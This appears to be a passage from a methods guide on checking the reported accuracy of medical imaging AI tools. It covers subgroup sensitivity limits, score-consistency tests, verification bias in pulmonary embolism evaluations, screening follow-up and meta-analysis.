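The AUC, the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one, gives weaker limits. At any threshold, every diseased case that the tool flags scores higher than every healthy case that it clears, so the AUC must be at least sensitivity × specificity. By the same reasoning, it can be at most 1 − (1 − sensitivity) × (1 − specificity). The foreign-body tool had an AUC of 0.89 and a specificity of 94.6% on the 70 patients, so these limits allow any sensitivity from 0% to 94%. The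 actual sensitivity was 71.4%.

The same formula applies to groups of patients. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI-based products*, used it to ask how badly a radiology tool could perform in one group while its overall sensitivity looked good. With S as the overall sensitivity and x as the group's share:

minimum sensitivity in the group = 1 − (1 − S) / x

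The collected studies had an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients on average. The lowest possible sensitivity for women is therefore 1 − 0.16 / 0.47, or 66%. For men, at 53% of patients, it is about 70%. The minimum drops quickly for smaller groups. Black patients made up a median of 9.8% of the cohorts that reported race. For a group of that size, the minimum is only about 49% even when overall sensitivity is 95%. At an overall sensitivity of 90%, the tool could miss every diseased patient in the group.

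The upper limit is S / x, which is below 100% only when the group's share is larger than S. For women in the example, the published figures are therefore consistent with any sensitivity from 66% to 100%.

Walston and colleagues define x as the group's share of the population. x should be the group's share of the diseased cases, because only those cases can be missed. The two shares are equal only if the disease is equally common in the group and in everyone else. If women made up 47% of patients but 30% of those with the disease, the minimum would be 47% instead of 66%. If they made up 60% of those with the disease, it would be 73%.

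In the foreign-body study, patients aged 40 and over made up 58 of the 70 people tested (83%) but 10 of the 14 with an inhaled object (71%). Overall sensitivity was 71.4%, so the tool missed four of the 14. If x is the older group's share of all patients, the formula gives a minimum sensitivity of 65.5% for that group, which is too high. If all four missed cases had been in the group, the tool would have found 6 of 10, or 60%. The formula gives this minimum when x is the group's share of patients with the disease. The group's actual sensitivity was 70%. For specificity, x should be the group's share of patients without the disease.

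These limits are the largest differences between groups that are consistent with the published figures, and the real differences will often be smaller. Narrowing the limits requires counts for each group, and the groups need to be large. Walston and colleagues estimate that a study comparing the sexes would need about 140 diseased patients of each sex to tell a sensitivity of 85% from one of 95%. The tuberculosis study they use as an example had 132 diseased patients in total.

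## Checking whether reported figures fit one table

Rebuilding a table assumes the published figures are correct, but the same arithmetic can test them. If a paper gives P and N with several rounded scores, readers can check whether any whole-number table with those totals produces all the scores. If none does, at least one figure is wrong, or the figures describe something other than a single table of those cases. The check doesn't require the images or the tool, and its simplest versions need only a calculator.

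### Checks by hand

Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it must lie between them. Baygin and colleagues give an example with a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.95, which no mix of patients could produce. Accuracy must also lie between PPV and NPV, because it is their average weighted by the numbers of positive and negative calls, and F1 must lie between precision and recall. These three checks work even if an evaluation reports no counts.

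If the paper gives the class totals, each percentage must also equal a whole number divided by its denominator, after rounding. A sensitivity of 80.5% is impossible with 100 diseased cases, since 80 detections give 80.0% and 81 give 81.0%. The smallest number of cases that can produce it is 41 (33 detected), and 77 (62 detected) also works. If a paper reports 80.5% with P = 100, it makes sense to check for exclusions or a change of unit before suspecting a misprint.

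Brown and Heathers applied the same idea to means in psychology papers and called it the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means). *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* reports that 36 of the 71 articles Brown and Heathers could test appeared to contain at least one impossible mean.

A single percentage becomes harder to prove wrong as the test set grows, and once the denominator reaches 1,000, some whole number matches any percentage with one decimal place. Combinations of scores can still conflict. In another of Baygin and colleagues' examples, a test set has 50 diseased and 150 healthy cases, with a sensitivity of 0.8400, a specificity of 0.9400 and an accuracy of 0.9133. The first two scores require 42 true positives and 141 true negatives, so accuracy should be 183/200, or 0.9150. Few readers would notice the conflict by eye, because all three values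 look plausible and accuracy lies between the other two.

### Searching every possible table

Fazekas and Kovács (2023) generalized these checks in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* and released the method as a free Python package, mlscorecheck. For a single test set, it runs the same search a reader would use to rebuild missing counts, but checks only whether any pair of TP and TN matches every score. Each score stands for a range of values, so 0.945 means anything from 0.9445 to 0.9455, or from 0.944 to 0.946 if it may have been truncated instead of rounded. If no pair matches, the scores and the class totals are inconsistent.

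For the 1,000 chest scans, this means trying 101 × 901 = 91,001 tables. Fazekas and Kovács shorten the search by working out which values of TN are possible for each TP. In one of their examples, a test set has 40 diseased and 70 healthy cases and the accuracy is 0.927. Allowing for digits cut off in reporting, the tool must have been right on 102 cases. If TP were 30, TN would have to be 72, which is more than the number of healthy cases, so the program can reject that TP. With this method, the chest-scan search takes 101 steps, and it becomes manageable to check test sets with millions of cases, which some imaging studies have because they count pixels.

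The mlscorecheck documentation gives an example with 100 positive and 200 negative cases, an accuracy of 0.9567, a sensitivity of 0.8545 and a specificity of 0.9734. The program flags these figures as inconsistent. A reader could reach the same answer by hand, because that sensitivity would require 85.45 true positives, which is not a whole number, and the sensitivity and specificity together would give an accuracy of about 0.934.

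If no table fits the reported scores, this proves, with no statistical uncertainty, that the scores and the assumptions about the experiment cannot both be right. The assumptions include P, N, the rounding, the definitions of the scores and the existence of a single table. The check does not show where the error is.

Finding at least one table that fits proves much less than finding none. In the running example, nine tables fit the rounded scores, so a miscount of four healthy patients could go undetected. Reporting more scores or more decimal places makes the test stricter.

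### What the method found in medical images

Fazekas and Kovács first used a version of the method in *A new baseline for retinal vessel segmentation* (2021). Retinal vessel segmentation programs mark which pixels in a photograph of the back of the eye belong to blood vessels. Many papers compare these programs on the same 20 test images from the public DRIVE collection, so their scores should be directly comparable.

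Each photograph is a disc in the middle of a rectangular frame, and the black surround makes up about 31% of the pixels. Any program can tell that a black pixel outside the disc is not a vessel. Some researchers nevertheless counted these pixels as true negatives, while others scored only the disc, and most papers did not state which. The choice changes the results even though the program's output stays the same. For a human annotator whose markings served as a comparison, the figures are:

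| Pixels counted | Accuracy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Disc only | 0.9473 | 0.9725 |
| Whole frame | 0.9636 | 0.9818 |

Both rows have the same number of errors. The surround adds only correct answers, so the error rate drops from 5.3% to 3.6%. Sensitivity does not change, because there are no vessels outside the disc.

The consistency test can distinguish scoring on the disc from scoring on the whole frame because the two imply different values of N. Vessels make up roughly one pixel in eight inside the disc but only about one in twelve in the whole frame, so the same sensitivity and specificity give a different accuracy in each case. Scores printed to four decimals are usually precise enough to show which region was scored. Fazekas and Kovács tested the scores in 100 papers under both assumptions. About 30% of the scores fitted neither, and the rest fitted one but not the other. The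 rankings in most of the papers therefore mixed figures that were not comparable, and a program scored on the whole frame could easily rank above a better one scored on the disc. Fazekas and Kovács converted the whole-frame scores to disc-only ones and published a corrected ranking.

Here the check also recovered an unreported detail of the method. The same ambiguity could affect any task in which part of the image is blank, and Fazekas and Kovács expect it in other work on retinal photographs, such as finding the optic disc.

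The researchers also examined the ten most cited papers on classifying skin lesion photographs in a 2021 survey. Three were unsuitable for testing. Of the other seven, two had no inconsistencies, three had a handful that may have been typing errors, and two had more serious problems. One of these two reported an accuracy above both sensitivity and specificity, and the researchers could not find any reading of the test set that fitted its scores. The other had averaged each score over both classes, weighted by class size, which makes "sensitivity" equal to accuracy and gives a "specificity" with no common interpretation. Its figures fitted once the researchers allowed for this, but its labels were misleading. A sample of ten highly cited papers cannot show how common such problems are, but other researchers have used scores from both papers with serious problems for comparison.

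### Averages that fit no single table

Cross-validation is the most common cause of false alarms. Developers can add up the counts from all the folds (the parts of the data they test on in turn) and calculate each score once, or calculate the score for each fold and average the results. Only the first method gives scores that must fit one table. Baygin and colleagues illustrate the difference with 500 cases in five folds of 100.

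| Fold | Diseased cases | Detected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 0.833 |
| 4 | 15 | 12 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 25 | 20 | 0.800 |
| All cases pooled | 100 | 84 | 0.840 |
| Mean of the folds | | | 0.847 |

The mean is higher because the 10 diseased cases in fold 2 count as much as the 30 in fold 3. With 100 diseased cases, no table gives a sensitivity of 0.847, so the single-table test flags it as inconsistent even though nobody made a mistake. Accuracy is 0.888 by either method because every fold has the same number of cases. A paper may therefore report an accuracy that fits one table and a sensitivity that doesn't.

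Averaging over folds and calculating from pooled counts often give similar results for the usual scores, but the difference can be much larger for ratios. In a five-fold example from Fazekas and Kovács, both methods give an accuracy of 0.829 and a sensitivity of 0.739, but the positive likelihood ratio is 8.1 as a mean of folds and 5.9 from pooled counts.

Papers often don't state whether they pooled or averaged scores across folds, so mlscorecheck has a separate function for each. The test for averages checks whether any set of fold tables, one per fold, could produce the published means. Five folds with only 10 diseased and 10 healthy cases each allow more than 10 billion combinations, too many to try one by one, so the program uses integer programming, a technique for finding whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear conditions. This restricts the test to accuracy, sensitivity, specificity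 and balanced accuracy. In one example in mlscorecheck's *Binary classification* documentation, the user supplies an F1 score and the program ignores it. The test also needs the number of diseased cases in each fold. If the paper doesn't give this, the program can try every possible split when the data set is small. A reader who doesn't know which method a paper used should run both tests, and call the scores inconsistent only if they fail both.

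Fazekas and Kovács applied the test for averages to a study that predicted premature birth from electrical recordings of the uterus. The study used 38 positive and 262 negative recordings, and reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a sensitivity of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733 from five-fold cross-validation. There are 918 ways to spread those recordings over five folds, and none of them can give the three scores. However, the study had also used synthetic positive recordings, which raised the number of positives to 244. With 244 positives, the test found a split that can give all three scores.

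This suggests that synthetic copies of the recordings ended up in the test folds, so the model was tested on near-duplicates of its training data. The fit alone shows only that this explanation is possible. But other researchers had already reproduced 11 such papers, including this one, and concluded that the same mistake was the most likely cause of the papers' near-perfect results. The result of the consistency test is compatible with their conclusion, and getting it didn't require rebuilding the model.

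### A stroke study with both averages and counts

Averages can also come from resampling, in which investigators repeatedly draw random samples from one test set and score each sample. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Neurologists-level interpretable CT-based deep neural network for prediction of hemorrhagic transformation*, tested a model that predicts from a CT scan whether bleeding will follow a stroke caused by a blocked artery. The test set had 61 scans from 61 patients. The model's accuracy was 74.52%, which lies between its sensitivity of 71.55% and its specificity of 80.29%, as it should. But no number of correct answers out of 61 gives 74.52%, since 45 is 73.77% and 46 is 75.41%. No fraction with a denominator of 61 or less gives the published sensitivity or specificity either.

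The methods section lists the usual formulas for a single table and does not mention averaging, but the reported figures look like averages over resamples. The sensitivities of the model and of the eight neurologists who read the same scans are all exact multiples of 0.05 percentage points, as they would be with 50 resamples of 40 diseased scans each. The specificities fit 50 resamples with 21 healthy scans each. Resampling would explain the failed check without any error in the figures, at least for sensitivity and specificity. It would not explain the third neurologist's published accuracy of 56.89%. With 40 diseased and 21 healthy scans, that neurologist's sensitivity of 44.30% and specificity of 92.57% imply an accuracy of 60.9%.

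A figure in the paper shows the confusion matrices for the model and each neurologist. Those counts are a better basis for further calculation than the averages because they give the denominator for each score. Scores calculated from them may not match the averages exactly, since a change in the result for one of 40 diseased scans changes sensitivity by 2.5 points.

Other simple checks on the same paper turn up problems that averaging cannot explain:

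- The eight neurologists' specificities average 89.4%, but the row of averages gives 80.67%. The other five averages in that row are correct. The published figure makes the neurologists look about as specific as the model, when they were about nine points better.
- The training set had 437 patients and the test set 61, which adds up to 498, but the study had only 474 patients. At least 24 patients must therefore have been in both sets. This probably flatters the model, because it had already seen other scans of those patients.
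- Two rival models called every scan positive, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. Their accuracy of 64.52% is 40/62, which 61 scans cannot give.
- The rivals' F1 score of 39.22% is the mean of 78.4% for the bleeding class and 0% for the other class. The model's F1 of 78.94% appears to be for the bleeding class alone. On that measure, calling every scan positive does about as well as the model.

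The last point matters most when comparing the models, because the paper's gap of about 40 points in F1 comes almost entirely from using two definitions. The model is still more useful than its rivals because it clears most scans of patients who did not later bleed.

### Four possible outcomes

Baygin and colleagues recommend sorting the results of these checks into four classes that distinguish failed checks from checks that were impossible to carry out.

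| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | At least one table gives exactly the printed values | P = 100, N = 900; sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.90, accuracy 0.89 |
| Consistent within rounding | A table gives the values only after rounding | P = 30, N = 170; sensitivity 0.833, specificity 0.900, accuracy 0.890 |
| Inconsistent | No table gives the values under the stated design | P = 50, N = 150; sensitivity 0.8400, specificity 0.9400, accuracy 0.9133 |
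| Not assessable | The paper gives too little information, or the test assumes the wrong design | Sensitivity 0.91, specificity 0.90 and accuracy 0.90 without class totals; fold averages tested as one table |

The difference between the first two classes matters little in practice. In the second example the tool found 25 of 30 diseased cases, which is 0.8333…, so the printed value would be inexact at any number of decimals. Readers do need to distinguish the last two classes. A paper that reports only an AUC, or only sensitivity without P, cannot fail a consistency test, so it may look more reliable than a paper that prints enough to reveal an error. A missing table is not evidence of either error or accuracy.

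Some inconsistencies can be found without class totals. For example, accuracy can't be higher than both sensitivity and specificity if all three describe the same cases.

### How common failures are, and what they show about authors

*The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) was an early large-scale check of this kind, covering 49 papers on predicting which parts of a computer program contain faults. About a third of the 2,456 results could not be checked because their confusion matrices could not be rebuilt. The article's text puts the number of such results at 823, but one of its tables gives 715, or 29%. Another 262 results were inconsistent, which is 10.7% of all results and, using the table's figure, about 15% of those that could be checked. Of the 35 papers with enough information, 16 had at least one inconsistent confusion matrix.

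Those figures may include false alarms, because the researchers used an older program, DConfusion, which Fazekas and Kovács criticise for ignoring averages over folds and not tracing rounding errors through the calculation. The figures may also miss errors, since a consistency check cannot detect a mistake that leaves the numbers compatible. The rate in AI imaging could be quite different. Baygin and colleagues have published a protocol for auditing 200 machine-learning papers but have not yet carried it out. The audit would calculate the share with inconsistencies among assessable papers only.

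A failed check shows that the published description and numbers do not match. It doesn't show why, and it is not evidence of fabrication. The causes in the cases above include a black border counted as correct answers, scores weighted over two classes, and unlabelled averages. Copying errors are another ordinary cause. The 2019 researchers planned to contact the affected researchers, and urged others who check for errors to be civil, since anyone can make such mistakes.

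Before writing to the authors, a reader should rule out errors on their own side. They should check that P and N come from the test set and count the same unit as the scores. They should also check whether the scores fit if the excluded cases are put back in, if the other class is counted as positive, or if the scores are averages across folds. If nothing works, a short message with the totals, the scores and the nearest possible values gives the authors something specific to answer. The message can also ask for the four counts, which would usually settle the matter. Until then, rebuilding a table from the figures is unwise, because the calculation would have to ignore at least one of them.

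How much a failure matters depends on its size. An accuracy that is 0.2 points off is probably a typing error and changes nothing for a clinic. At the other extreme, the inconsistency in the premature-birth study pointed to a flaw that undermined the whole result.

Passing this check does not show that an evaluation is sound. The four counts can agree with every published score even if the reference standard is wrong or radiologists checked only a small share of the scans, as in the evaluation of a lung-clot tool on 5,042 scans.

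## When scans the AI called negative were never checked

Investigators sometimes report all four counts after applying the reference standard to the scans the tool flagged but to few or none of those it called negative. They count every unchecked negative as a true negative, so only TP and FP are observed, and FN and TN are largely assumed. Methodologists call this design partial verification and the resulting error verification bias.

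Investigators use the design mainly to save work, and it saves the most where disease is rare. In *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, the study of 5,042 CT scans from a London hospital trust, the tool flagged 93 scans. Checking the rest would have required two consultants to read 4,949 more scans, nearly all of them healthy. The investigators call this unfeasible given the shortage of radiologists, and settled on 200 as a compromise. Sometimes the obstacle is the reference standard itself, as in the example *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives of the prostate-specific antigen (PSA) blood test. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA exceeds a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer.

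### How the error arises

In the running example of 1,000 chest scans, the tool flags 170 and calls 830 negative, 20 of them wrongly. Suppose the investigators check all 170 flagged scans but only a random 83 of the negatives, one in ten. On average they will find two of the 20 missed cases. They can then build the table in three ways.

| Method | TP | FN | FP | TN | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
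| Use only the checked scans | 80 | 2 | 90 | 81 | 97.6% | 47.4% |
| Count unchecked negatives as healthy | 80 | 2 | 90 | 828 | 97.6% | 90.2% |
| Scale up the checked negatives | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 | 80.0% | 90.0% |

The first row shows the usual pattern. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a guide to sources of bias, warns that verifying mainly positive results makes sensitivity too high and specificity too low. In the second row, specificity is nearly correct, because only 18 of the 828 supposed true negatives are missed cases. Sensitivity is unchanged and still too high, because those 18 are nine-tenths of all the missed cases. A reader who sees a believable specificity may therefore trust a sensitivity that is far too high.

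The predictive values in the first row are correct (PPV 47.1%, NPV 97.6%) because the investigators checked every flagged scan and a random sample of the others. The assumption in the second row raises NPV to 99.8%.

### The correction of Begg and Greenes

The third row uses a method proposed by Begg and Greenes. It needs only the number of negative calls, the number of those that someone checked, and the number of checked ones that turned out to have the disease:

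- disease rate among checked negatives = 2 / 83 = 2.4%
- FN = 830 × 2/83 = 20
- TN = 830 − 20 = 810

If the investigators checked only some of the flagged scans, the same steps give TP and FP. With A flagged scans, B negative ones, and predictive values taken from the checked scans, the whole correction fits in one line:

sensitivity = (PPV × A) / (PPV × A + (1 − NPV) × B)

The method assumes that, among scans with the same result from the tool, the decision to check a scan had nothing to do with whether the patient was ill. Choosing the scans to check at random ensures this. If radiologists picked the negatives that looked suspicious, applying the disease rate in that group to the unchecked negatives would overestimate the number of missed cases, and the corrected sensitivity would be too low. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes an extension for studies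 in which the results of several screening tests determine who gets checked. The disease rate must then be estimated from checked patients with the same combination of results.

The correction is also unreliable when the checked negatives contain few cases, because it multiplies a handful of scans by a large factor. Simulations in the PSA paper showed that such corrections were inadequate in that situation.

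### The London evaluation

The London study tested Aidoc's tool for detecting incidental pulmonary embolism, a lung clot found on a scan ordered for another reason. Two radiologists read the 93 flagged scans and 107 randomly chosen scans the tool had called negative, without knowing its results, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed an embolism in 81 of the flagged scans. They excluded one negative scan as unsuitable and found an embolism in 3 of the other 106.

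The paper gives one table for the 199 checked scans and one for the full cohort, and explains that the second treats unreviewed negatives as true negatives. The last row below, which is not in the paper, is recalculated from the published counts by applying the rate of 3/106 to all 4,948 negatives.

| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Sensitivity | Specificity | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked scans | 81 | 3 | 12 | 103 | 96.4% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
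| Full cohort, as published | 81 | 3 | 12 | 4,945 | 96.4% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Full cohort, corrected | 81 | 140 | 12 | 4,808 | 36.6% | 99.8% | 97.2% |

On this estimate, the tool found 81 of about 221 emboli, a sensitivity of 37%. The published interval for sensitivity, 89.9% to 99.3%, is far higher because it is based only on the 84 known emboli. The abstract's prevalence of 1.6% is 81/5,041, which omits even the three known misses. The 4,945 true negatives also seem to include the 61 scans the software rejected, since the four confusion-matrix counts add up to one less than the total number of scans.

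The corrected sensitivity is very uncertain. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) method, which the London study used for its own intervals, gives a disease rate of 0.6% to 8.0% among the AI-negative scans. That range implies 29 to 398 missed emboli and a sensitivity of 17% to 74%. The Wilson formula gives a sensitivity of 17% to 63%. If the radiologists had found two emboli among the 106 scans, the sensitivity estimate would have been 46%, and with four it would have been 30%.

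A sample of 106 could not have shown that sensitivity was high, even if the radiologists had found no embolisms in it. When n random checks turn up no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the rule of three). With 106 clean scans the limit would be 3/106, the same as the rate the radiologists actually observed. Ruling out a sensitivity below 80% would have required about 730 randomly chosen scans that the AI called negative, without a single embolism among them.

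The investigators acknowledge that they reviewed only 2.2% of the negatives and may have undercounted false negatives. But they also describe their "highly biased sampling" as a possible worst case for specificity, NPV and accuracy, and offer the full-cohort figures as what those measures could have been. That is reasonable for specificity but backwards for NPV, because the 97.2% from the random sample is the better estimate. They don't mention sensitivity here, although it is the measure most affected.

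There are good reasons to think that 37% is too low. The radiologists noted that one of the three missed scans showed a chronic web, a scar-like remnant of an old clot, and another showed a tumour growing into the pulmonary artery. A reader could reasonably decide that neither is the kind of embolism the tool is meant to find. Counting only the third scan gives a sensitivity of 63%, with a range from 24% to 99%. The corrected table also implies that 4.4% of patients had an embolism, whereas a meta-analysis cited in the London paper gives 2.6%. If 2.6% were right for these patients, the tool's 81 detections would mean a sensitivity of 62%. But 2.6% may be too low for this trust, because many studies count only the emboli that radiologists reported, and because the trust treats many cancer patients, who have more emboli.

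The paper also contains a small inconsistency. It reports a specificity of 89.7% for the checked scans, but 103/115 is 89.6%. The reported value matches 104/116, the result if the excluded scan is counted as a true negative. The published NPV and accuracy fit either version, so the investigators probably calculated the scores on 200 scans and the table on 199. This error is harmless, whereas the full-cohort counts and scores hide a much larger problem with sensitivity even though they match each other perfectly.

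### How other evaluations of the same tool checked negatives

Other hospitals have tested Aidoc's tool for incidental emboli, and their results help to judge the London estimate. In three of these studies, researchers rechecked a scan the tool had called negative only if the original radiology report mentioned an embolism. The studies are Batra, Xi and colleagues (2022), *Detection of Incidental Pulmonary Embolism on Conventional Contrast-Enhanced Chest CT*; Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues (2023), *Added value of an artificial intelligence algorithm*; and Topff, Ranschaert and colleagues (2023), *Artificial Intelligence Tool for Detection and Worklist Prioritization Reduces Time to Diagnosis*. The researchers therefore counted a scan as a true negative if both the tool and the radiologist had missed an embolism on it.

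This matters because radiologists often overlook emboli on routine scans. In the first two periods of the study by Topff and colleagues, radiologists working without the tool missed 47 of the 105 known emboli in their reports. All 47 are known only because the tool found them. Those reports were also the only check on the scans the tool had called negative.

*Incidental pulmonary embolism in patients with cancer* (Wiklund, Medson and Elf, 2022) shows how much sensitivity can be overstated when negative scans go unchecked. One radiologist read all 1,892 scans before the AI tool processed them, and the study identified 75 emboli, only 16 of which were in the original reports. The tool found 68 of the 75, a sensitivity of 90.7%. The seven it missed were also absent from the original reports. If the investigators had checked only scans that the tool or a report had flagged, they would have counted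 68 true positives and no false negatives, and published a sensitivity of 100%.

This study is also the best evidence against an estimate as low as 37%. The tool missed emboli in 7 of the 1,821 scans it did not flag, or 0.4%. At that rate, it would have missed emboli in about 19 London scans, and its sensitivity there would be 81%. But a single reader can overlook small clots, and nobody reread scans that both the first reader and the tool called negative.

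A partial remedy is to calculate the share of emboli in the original reports that the tool also found, because radiologists wrote those reports without it. From the published figures, this share is 29 of 36 (81%) for Batra and colleagues and 39 of 42 (93%) for Langius-Wiffen and colleagues, slightly below their published sensitivities of 82.5% and 95.5%. These shares probably still overstate sensitivity, because radiologists are more likely to report larger clots, which are also easier for a tool to find. In the Swedish patients studied by Wiklund and colleagues, reported emboli involved a median of five vessels and unreported ones a median of two.

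*AI boosts rads' identification of incidental PE on CT imaging*, by Yee, describes a Mayo Clinic study in which a team led by Ronald Kuzo ran an AI tool on 14,453 scans. The tool found 224 emboli and the radiologists found 218, making 254 different emboli between them. If those were all the emboli, the tool's sensitivity would be 88%. The team then re-read 1,400 of the scans that both had called negative and found eight more emboli. At that rate, the roughly 14,100 scans that both called negative would contain about 81 emboli, bringing the total to 335. Sensitivity is then 66.9% for the tool, 65.1% for the radiologists and 75.8% for the two together. Yee's article gives these same three percentages but labels them specificity, which must be a mistake for a tool with only 94 false positives in 14,453 scans.

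Eight cases is also a small number, and the 95% interval around it is consistent with a sensitivity of about 54% to 78% for the tool. The estimate is still much more certain than London's, because the team re-read 13 times as many negatives and 30 of the emboli the tool missed were already in the reports. If the tool missed emboli in London at the same rate as at Mayo, its sensitivity in London would be about 68%.

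| Evaluation | Scans | Negatives that radiologists checked | Published sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiklund and colleagues | 1,892 | All, by one reader | 90.7% |
| Batra and colleagues | 3,003 | Those with an embolism in the report | 82.5% |
| Langius-Wiffen and colleagues | 3,089 | Those with an embolism in the report | 95.5% |
| Topff and colleagues | 11,736 | Those with an embolism in the report | 91.6% |
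| London | 5,042 | 107 chosen at random | 96.4% |
| Mayo Clinic | 14,453 | Those with an embolism in the report, and 1,400 others | 66.9% |

Together, these studies suggest that the tool's sensitivity in London was well above 37% and well below 96%. The patients, scanners and definitions differ too much between hospitals for a more exact estimate.

Some evaluations avoid partial verification by treating the original report as the truth for every scan. Scans with emboli that both the radiologist and the tool missed still count as true negatives. O'Herlihy and colleagues used this approach in Dublin, where the tool found 21 of 32 reported emboli. The radiologists also received the tool's alerts, which favours the tool, yet its sensitivity was only 65.6%.

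Errors in the reference standard can also make a tool look worse than it is. *Evaluating the Clinical Utility and Diagnostic Impact of AI Triage* (Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o to sort 37,272 radiology reports. A commercial tool from an unnamed maker flagged 354 of the 538 scans labelled as showing an incidental embolism (65.8%). In an earlier test on 500 reports, GPT-4o had a specificity of 96.1%. Its specificity must have been higher on the full set, because 96.1% would have produced more than 1,400 false positives, and only 538 scans were labelled positive. But if it mislabelled even 0.3% of the reports without an embolism, about 110 of the 538 labels would be false, and any of those scans the tool did not flag would be wrongly counted as misses. If the tool flagged none of them, its sensitivity would be about 83%.

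### Screening, where missed cases appear later

In screening, investigators count a cancer that appears within a set period after a clear result as a false negative. They rely on this follow-up because they cannot take biopsies from healthy women, and a second reader checking a sample of the negative images may not see the cancer either. Patients with positive and negative results then have different reference standards, which the radiology guide calls differential verification. Its example is an older study of lung scans for embolism, in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had an X-ray examination of the lung arteries, the reference standard, and the investigators relied on follow-up for the other 74.

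The follow-up period has to suit the disease. Breast cancer grows slowly enough for years of follow-up to make sense, but clots can form in a matter of days. Mansuri and colleagues also looked at patients who had a dedicated scan for embolism within 30 days of the first scan. Of the 106 with an embolism confirmed on the later scan, the tool had flagged 28 (26%), but many of the other 78 may have had no embolism to find on the first scan.

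In breast screening, the missed cases are interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) defines them as cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last scheduled one. The paper reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In one group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

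The trial's early results could not include sensitivity. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarises the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. Radiologists called back 2.2% of women for further tests with AI and 2.0% without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. All these figures depend only on women with a positive result, whose diagnosis was known soon afterwards, so they exclude the cancers that screening missed.

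The last women joined in December 2022, so their two years of follow-up ran until December 2024. The investigators then had to collect the diagnoses and analyse them, and they published the sensitivities in January 2026: 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, with a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. The abstract gives rates of 1.55 and 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women. With about 53,000 women in each group, the counts behind the percentages must be close to these:

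| Group | Found at screening (TP) | Interval cancers (FN) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 338 | 82 | 80.5% |
| Without AI | 262 | 93 | 73.8% |

Most of the gain in sensitivity therefore comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening. There were only 11 fewer interval cancers, which could easily be due to chance (rate ratio 0.88, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

Follow-up greatly reduces verification bias but does not remove it. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of women with cancer, yet the counts add up to 420 and 355. Chance may account for part of the gap. Some of the extra cancers found with AI probably have counterparts in the other group that caused no symptoms within two years, and a few might never have caused any. The table counts women with these undetected cancers as true negatives, so both sensitivities are likely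 to be somewhat too high, especially for the group without AI.

Longer follow-up reveals more of the missed cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 mammograms that the British health service had already taken, so the 39 months of follow-up were already on record. Sensitivity was 54.1% for the AI and 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram, and the AI flagged 25% of the interval cancers.

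These figures are much lower than the Swedish ones, but they don't show that the British radiologists or Google's system are worse, because the studies measured different things. The Swedish figures describe a whole screening process, usually with two readers, while the British figures describe a single reader or the AI alone. The British service also invites women every three years, so the 39-month follow-up probably includes cancers found in the next round, some of which were too small to see on the first mammogram or had not yet begun. The comparison between the AI and the radiologists within the British study is still fair, because both are judged against the same list of cancers. Sensitivities from screening studies with different follow-up periods can't be fairly ranked against each other, and a screening paper that gives a sensitivity without stating any follow-up has probably counted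 only the cancers found at screening.

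## Combining studies when some lack a complete table

Reviewers need all four counts from each study they pool in a meta-analysis. When a paper omits them, reviewers must either recover the counts or leave the study out, and either choice can change the pooled estimate.

### Why pooling needs the counts

Reviewers start from TP and P, and from TN and N, instead of percentages so that large studies get more weight than small ones. Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, recommends the bivariate model, among other methods, for combining the studies.

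The model has two levels. The first describes chance within each study:

- TP follows a binomial distribution with P trials and a probability equal to the study's true sensitivity.
- TN follows a binomial distribution with N trials and a probability equal to the study's true specificity.

(A binomial distribution describes, for example, the number of heads in a fixed number of tosses of a coin that may be biased.)

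The second level allows true accuracy to differ between studies, since patients, scanners and thresholds differ. The model converts each true sensitivity and specificity p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and treats each study's pair as a draw from a two-dimensional normal distribution. The distribution's five unknowns are the two means, the spread around each mean, and the correlation between sensitivity and specificity. Converting the means back to percentages gives the pooled sensitivity and specificity.

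The correlation is usually negative because a study with a lower threshold catches more disease and raises more false alarms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Panoramic Radiographic Signs for Predicting Inferior Alveolar Nerve Injury* (Othman and Alolayan, 2026) pooled studies of warning signs that dentists look for on X-rays before removing a lower wisdom tooth. The studies did not involve AI, but the statistics are the same. For the three signs with the most data, the correlation was between −0.28 and −0.72, probably because some dentists called a sign present more readily than others.

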